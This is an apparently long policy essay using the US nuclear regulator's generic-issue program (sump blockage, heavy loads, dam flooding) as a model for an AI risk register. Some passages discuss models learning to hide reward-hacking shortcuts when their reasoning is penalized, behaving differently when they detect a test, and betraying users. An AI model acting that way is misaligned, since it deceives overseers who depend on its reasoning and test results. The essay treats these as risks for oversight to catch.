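| Interim measure | Developers keep penalties off the reasoning, check each training run for accidental ones before release, and report any they find. After such a run, they may not cite clean reasoning as evidence of safety without a separate check of what the model did. |
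| Owner | A named manager at the regulator, with a budget for tests and a date for the next review |
| Closure test | Outside testers use tasks where a model's actions reveal whether it took a shortcut. They compare models trained with and without the penalty. The issue closes when a monitoring method catches shortcuts equally well in both, for models from at least three developers. |

The closure test is the most important line. If the regulator counted openly discussed shortcuts, a model that had only learned to hide them would look like a success. The test has to measure what the model did, independently of what it wrote. The station blackout rule led the NRC to a related conclusion, that new regulations or their supporting documents should include quantitative objectives so that the agency can later tell whether the regulations worked.

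A careful developer might voluntarily take these interim precautions and publish what it learned, but that would not oblige other developers to check their own training runs or disclose what they find. A government institute that tests models could look for the same effect across several companies, but without regulatory powers it could not make them change their training. A regulator with a register would impose a duty on every affected developer, name an official who has to keep working on the question after public interest fades, and publish the condition for closing it.

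A register would also let the regulator respond proportionately to early evidence. A worrying result from one company's training run would be ample reason to open an entry, pay for a comparison across developers and ask for inexpensive precautions until the results are in. It would be a weak basis for a permanent rule, though, because other models might react differently.

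## The case against: slow closures and problems that resist measurement

The NRC issued binding rules on station blackout and shutdown failures, but other issues stayed open for decades or came back after the agency had closed them. In 2007 the agency also confirmed that it would not accept questions much like the ones AI regulators face. Reactors are also easier to measure than AI models and change far more slowly.

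### Listing a hazard without fixing it

If a large pipe breaks in a pressurized water reactor, the cooling water drains into the sump, a pit at the bottom of the containment building, and emergency pumps send it back to the core. The escaping jet can strip insulation off pipes and paint off walls. If this debris clogs the strainers in front of the pumps, the core can lose its cooling.

The NRC made sump blockage a USI (A-43) in January 1979 and resolved it in October 1985 with revised guidance and a letter to plant owners, according to its *Issue 191*. Research on boiling water reactors then found ways a strainer could clog that nobody had considered, and plants found failing paint that could add to the debris. The NRC took up the problem again in September 1996 as GSI-191. The staff at first classed it as "nearly-resolved" because an action plan existed, but ranked it HIGH in 1998.

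It stayed open for almost 23 years. Calculations in 2001 showed that the danger was credible for American pressurized water reactors. In 2004 the NRC told owners to say how and when they would evaluate their sumps, and nearly all committed to modifying their strainers. Tests completed in August 2005 showed that chemical reactions in the sump water could produce solids, so the staff had to find out how much these would restrict the flow. Some owners relied on a vendor's tests to argue that a broken pipe would create less debris than the NRC assumed. The staff rejected those tests in March 2010. A month later, industry representatives proposed closing the issue, arguing that operators would very probably notice a leak before a large pipe broke. The staff rejected that too.

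In December 2012 the commissioners approved three ways to resolve the issue. A plant with little fibrous insulation could show that less than 15 grams of fiber per fuel assembly would reach the core. Other plants could take more time for tests or a risk analysis if they took extra precautions in the meantime. They could also analyze the strainers and the core by separate methods.

Writing for the advocacy group Union of Concerned Scientists (UCS), Lochbaum (2014) complained in *No Undue Risk* that this "high priority" problem was still unresolved at many reactors after 18 years. In March 2018, Lochbaum reported from the NRC's dashboard that fewer than half of the affected reactors had made the fixes, and that the NRC had verified them at fewer than 35 percent.

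The NRC closed the generic issue in July 2019, before it had finished with the individual plants. Its *Generic Issue Management Control System Report* gives two reasons for the closure: every owner had significantly enlarged the strainers, and tests and evaluations had shown a low risk of core damage from debris that got through them. The catalogue entry that records the closure also lists about 15 sites where the effects of debris inside the reactor vessel were still an open item.

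Some of this delay is defensible because the staff kept learning that the problem was worse than they had thought. The NRC's handling of heavy loads is harder to defend. A loaded cask of spent fuel weighs nearly 100 tons, and a crane that drops one could crush stored fuel or break the floor of the pool and let the water drain out. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists, the NRC put this problem in its top category in 1977 as A-36 and closed it in July 1980 with a report that required nothing of plant owners. The problem returned in April 1999 as GI-186, and the NRC eventually closed it again after three notices, each stating that owners did not have to act or reply. This sequence of documents reflects badly on the NRC, even though the account is sarcastic and doesn't estimate how much owners improved their cranes voluntarily.

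Flooding after a dam failure, GI-204, is a more mixed case. NRC staff proposed the issue in July 2010, eight months before the Fukushima accident, and the agency made it part of the flood reviews that followed. Owners recalculated their flood hazards with modern methods and decided whether they needed interim protection, which NRC inspectors then checked. Six sites had to do the most detailed assessment, and the NRC concluded that none of them needed further regulatory action. Nieh (2020), in *Closure Recommendation for Generic Issue 204*, credited the reviews with voluntary safety improvements at many sites. Lochbaum pointed out in 2018 that only 13.1 percent of the affected reactors had implemented fixes. That number probably makes the program look worse than it was, since the reviews ended without the NRC ordering any fixes.

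The broadest attack came from POGO, also an advocacy group. In 1996 it found that 33 of the 62 high-priority issues the NRC had resolved since 1984 had ended with no new requirement. It also counted 76 high-priority improvements that plants had not yet made, and 389 that owners said they had made but the NRC had not verified. The 33 closures are weaker evidence than POGO thought, because research sometimes shows that a danger is small. The other two figures are more troubling, because the NRC had already decided that those changes were worthwhile. POGO also noted that steam generator tubes had ruptured at six plants after the NRC "resolved" the problem of degraded tubes in 1988.

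The NRC says in the abstract of its catalogue that its staff resolved the issues that posed a significant potential risk "in a timely manner", which is hard to accept for GSI-191. A better defense is that plants took precautions while they waited. In 2003 the NRC asked owners of pressurized water reactors to confirm that their sumps met the rules or to describe their interim measures. All of them replied with measures and possible operator actions, but this was seven years after the issue opened.

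It is also unclear whether the list caused the delays. POGO quotes former NRC chairman Ivan Selin, who complained that when the agency raised a problem with motor-operated valves, the industry denied it without investigating, so the NRC had to spend its own time and money proving the problem existed. Lochbaum argues that the industry likewise resisted the rule on shutdown failures until shutdown systems failed at the Browns Ferry and Salem plants. Without a list, owners would have had the same reasons to resist, and outsiders would have found the delay harder to see. POGO and Lochbaum both took their figures largely from NRC records.

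Each entry in an AI register should show separately whether the regulator has chosen a remedy, how many developers have applied it, and how many of those the regulator has checked, because a single "finished" label doesn't distinguish these stages. The interim measures should have their own deadline, much shorter than seven years.

### Questions that need research first

For many AI problems, nobody knows how likely the harm is, and researchers have not agreed on an experiment that would show it. The NRC's program did not accept such questions. One of the 2007 changes listed in the NRC's *Appendix G* excluded any issue whose significance the staff could establish only through long-term studies or experiments. The NRC described this as consistent with its existing process. Between 1983 and 1999, the staff had already classed work that would increase their own knowledge and certainty about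 safety as a "licensing issue", which kept it out of the ranking of safety issues.

The rule mattered for high-energy arc faults, powerful electrical discharges that can destroy equipment and start fires. Tests suggested that aluminum parts might make the faults worse. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *High Energy Arc Faults and the Nuclear Plant Fire Protection IOU* describes one test in which an arc lasted about seven seconds in a 480-volt cabinet with aluminum conductors. The NRC added the problem to the program in August 2017 and notified the owners of all operating plants that month. Two years later it was still running tests and planned to use the results in risk studies of pilot plants.

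An NRC review panel then concluded that the agency could not determine the risk without long-term research to develop a method. The proposed issue therefore no longer met one of the seven screening criteria, and the NRC removed it from the program. The NRC continued the work through research with the Electric Power Research Institute, which the power industry funds, and through a separate agency procedure for risk-informed decisions.

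So the NRC did not abandon the question, but it no longer applied the program's stages and target dates to it. An AI regulator that copied the rule would exclude many of the problems it most needs to track. For example, the question of whether penalizing a model's written reasoning teaches it to hide shortcuts would probably fail the same test, because researchers would need long experiments to estimate the harm.

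The exclusion is sensible because an agency can't promise that an experiment will give a clear answer in 18 months, even if it can promise to finish a review in that time. A list full of research questions would therefore always look late. Still, the regulator doesn't have to copy the exclusion, and GSI-191 itself began with a request for more research. A register could accept research questions and give them interim measures and review dates instead of a closing date. But some entries might then stay open indefinitely, and outsiders would find it difficult to tell slow research from neglect.

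### Ranking without accident frequencies

The NRC's ranking formula depended on accident frequencies, which its staff could estimate from plant event reports and earlier risk assessments. An AI regulator has no comparable record for the worst harms, because they have not happened or have happened too rarely for anyone to estimate their frequency.

Some AI measurements are quite precise, but they measure capability rather than risk. A tester might find, for example, that a model completes half of a set of programming tasks that each take a skilled person a day. A more capable model can presumably do more damage if something goes wrong, but the score gives neither the probability that something will go wrong nor the size of the damage.

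Tests of how often a model misbehaves are closer to what the NRC used. A developer can multiply the failure rate per use by the number of uses to get the expected number of failures, just as the NRC could multiply a shutdown system's failure rate by the number of times a plant needed it. For common, minor failures, a developer may even be able to estimate the rate better than the NRC could, because people use popular models far more often than reactors shut down.

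The method does not work well for rare and serious failures. Suppose a tester runs 10,000 independent trials and sees no failure. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of that result is (1 − p)^10,000, which falls to 5 percent when p is about 0.0003. The tester can therefore rule out, with 95 percent confidence, only rates above roughly 3 in 10,000. If people use the model a million times a day, it could still fail 300 times a day. The calculation assumes that the trials resemble ordinary use and that the model does not behave differently when it detects a test. The formula also treats failures as independent, but every copy of a model has the same weaknesses, so a person who finds one way to misuse it can do so repeatedly.

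Supporters of a register can reply that the NRC's numbers were also rough and that its staff adjusted the results by judgment. This is a good argument for sorting, since a regulator can put problems into three or four broad groups without precise frequencies, but it is weaker for the cost test. An engineer who guesses the failure rate of an unfamiliar pump has decades of data on other pumps, while someone guessing about an unprecedented AI accident has much less evidence to use. If two honest estimates of the harm differ by a factor of 10,000, dividing the cost of a fix by either one will not settle whether the fix is worthwhile.

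Measurement also matters when the regulator decides whether a problem is solved. Suppose researchers want to make a model less sycophantic, meaning less inclined to tell users what they want to hear. If they have a reliable test for sycophancy, they can try a method, see whether the score improves, and try again.

Many important questions have no such score. For example, nobody can directly count how often a model would betray its users in a situation that has never occurred. An agency that reports how many entries it closes will be tempted to fill its register with problems that can be scored, and its closure rate will then look excellent even if it makes no progress on the rest.

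GSI-191 suggests a partial answer. The limit of 15 grams of fiber per fuel assembly is a clear closure test, but the NRC did not have it when the issue opened in 1996. The commissioners approved it as one of the options 16 years later. For an AI problem without a test, the first task on the register could be to develop one. The regulator would need staff who could reject a bad test, as the NRC's staff did when they turned down the vendor's results on debris.

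### Years of review, months of change

Suppose that the length of task AI models can complete doubles every 3.6 months. Under the NRC's 2015 targets, screening alone takes 9 to 18 months, or 2.5 to 5 doublings. The tasks that models can complete would become roughly 6 to 32 times longer before the regulator decided whether to accept a question. Assessment and implementation would then take at least another six years.

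The NRC could take its time partly because its reactors changed little. A pressurized water reactor running in 1996 was, apart from modifications, the same machine in 2019, so a good reason for letting it run could remain valid for years. But a reason for allowing the release of one AI model may not apply to its successor a few months later. I think this is the most serious objection, because it undermines the interim measures that make slow closure tolerable.

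AI could also speed up the research. It would probably help most with problems where fixes can be scored automatically, because an AI system could try many of them without waiting for a person to judge each one. Repairs can also be quicker for AI models than for reactors. Reactor owners often have to wait for a refueling outage, while a developer can update a model on its own servers for all users at once. However, the developer cannot recall a model whose weights people have already downloaded.

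But research caused only part of the delay in resolving GSI-191. The NRC also had to ask most plant owners for more information, argue with the industry about what counted as proof, and review the plants one at a time. Faster experiments would not end such disputes. An AI regulator would therefore do better to hold reviews when new models are released than on fixed dates. A developer's permission to rely on an interim measure could lapse with each major release unless the developer showed that the measure still worked.

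### The complaint that the NRC is too cautious

Many critics of the NRC think it regulates too much and would not want AI companies to face anything similar. The Breakthrough Institute, a research organization that wants more nuclear power, makes a more careful version of this complaint in *The NRC's Problem Isn't Caution. It's Architecture*. It argues that the NRC pursued safety alone for decades and left the benefits of nuclear energy out of its decisions. In its view, this produced very safe plants and a costly, unpredictable system. The institute also blames the way the commissioners vote. When only three of the five seats are filled, one commissioner can hold up a decision indefinitely by not voting. In the 2024 ADVANCE Act, Congress explicitly told the NRC to consider the benefits to society.

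The generic issues program is partly an exception, since both its ranking formula and the backfit rule included a cost test. These tests can stop a regulator from imposing an expensive change for a tiny gain in safety, but they don't assess whether society would be better off with more of the technology, which is the institute's larger question. The NRC's formula included the price of replacement power during a repair shutdown, but not the value of a plant that nobody built because licensing took too long.

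For AI, the benefits lost to delay could be the largest cost, and the cost estimate leaves them out. If a regulator delays a model that would have helped doctors or scientists, the developer's compliance bill is a small part of the loss. The regulator could count the lost benefits as a cost, but it would then be dividing one very uncertain number by another.

The institute proposes making safety, security and legal compliance minimum conditions, with the NRC weighing benefits and other aims only among the options that meet them. This resembles the backfit rule, under which the NRC does not consider cost when deciding what adequate protection requires. An AI regulator would still have to decide what adequate protection means for a model.

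The complaints from POGO and the Breakthrough Institute can be reconciled. The NRC can be lenient toward operating plants and demanding toward new ones, because the backfit rule limits new requirements on existing plants, while new designs have to address the issues in the catalogue. With AI, the same arrangement could keep an older, less safe model in use while its safer replacement waits for approval.
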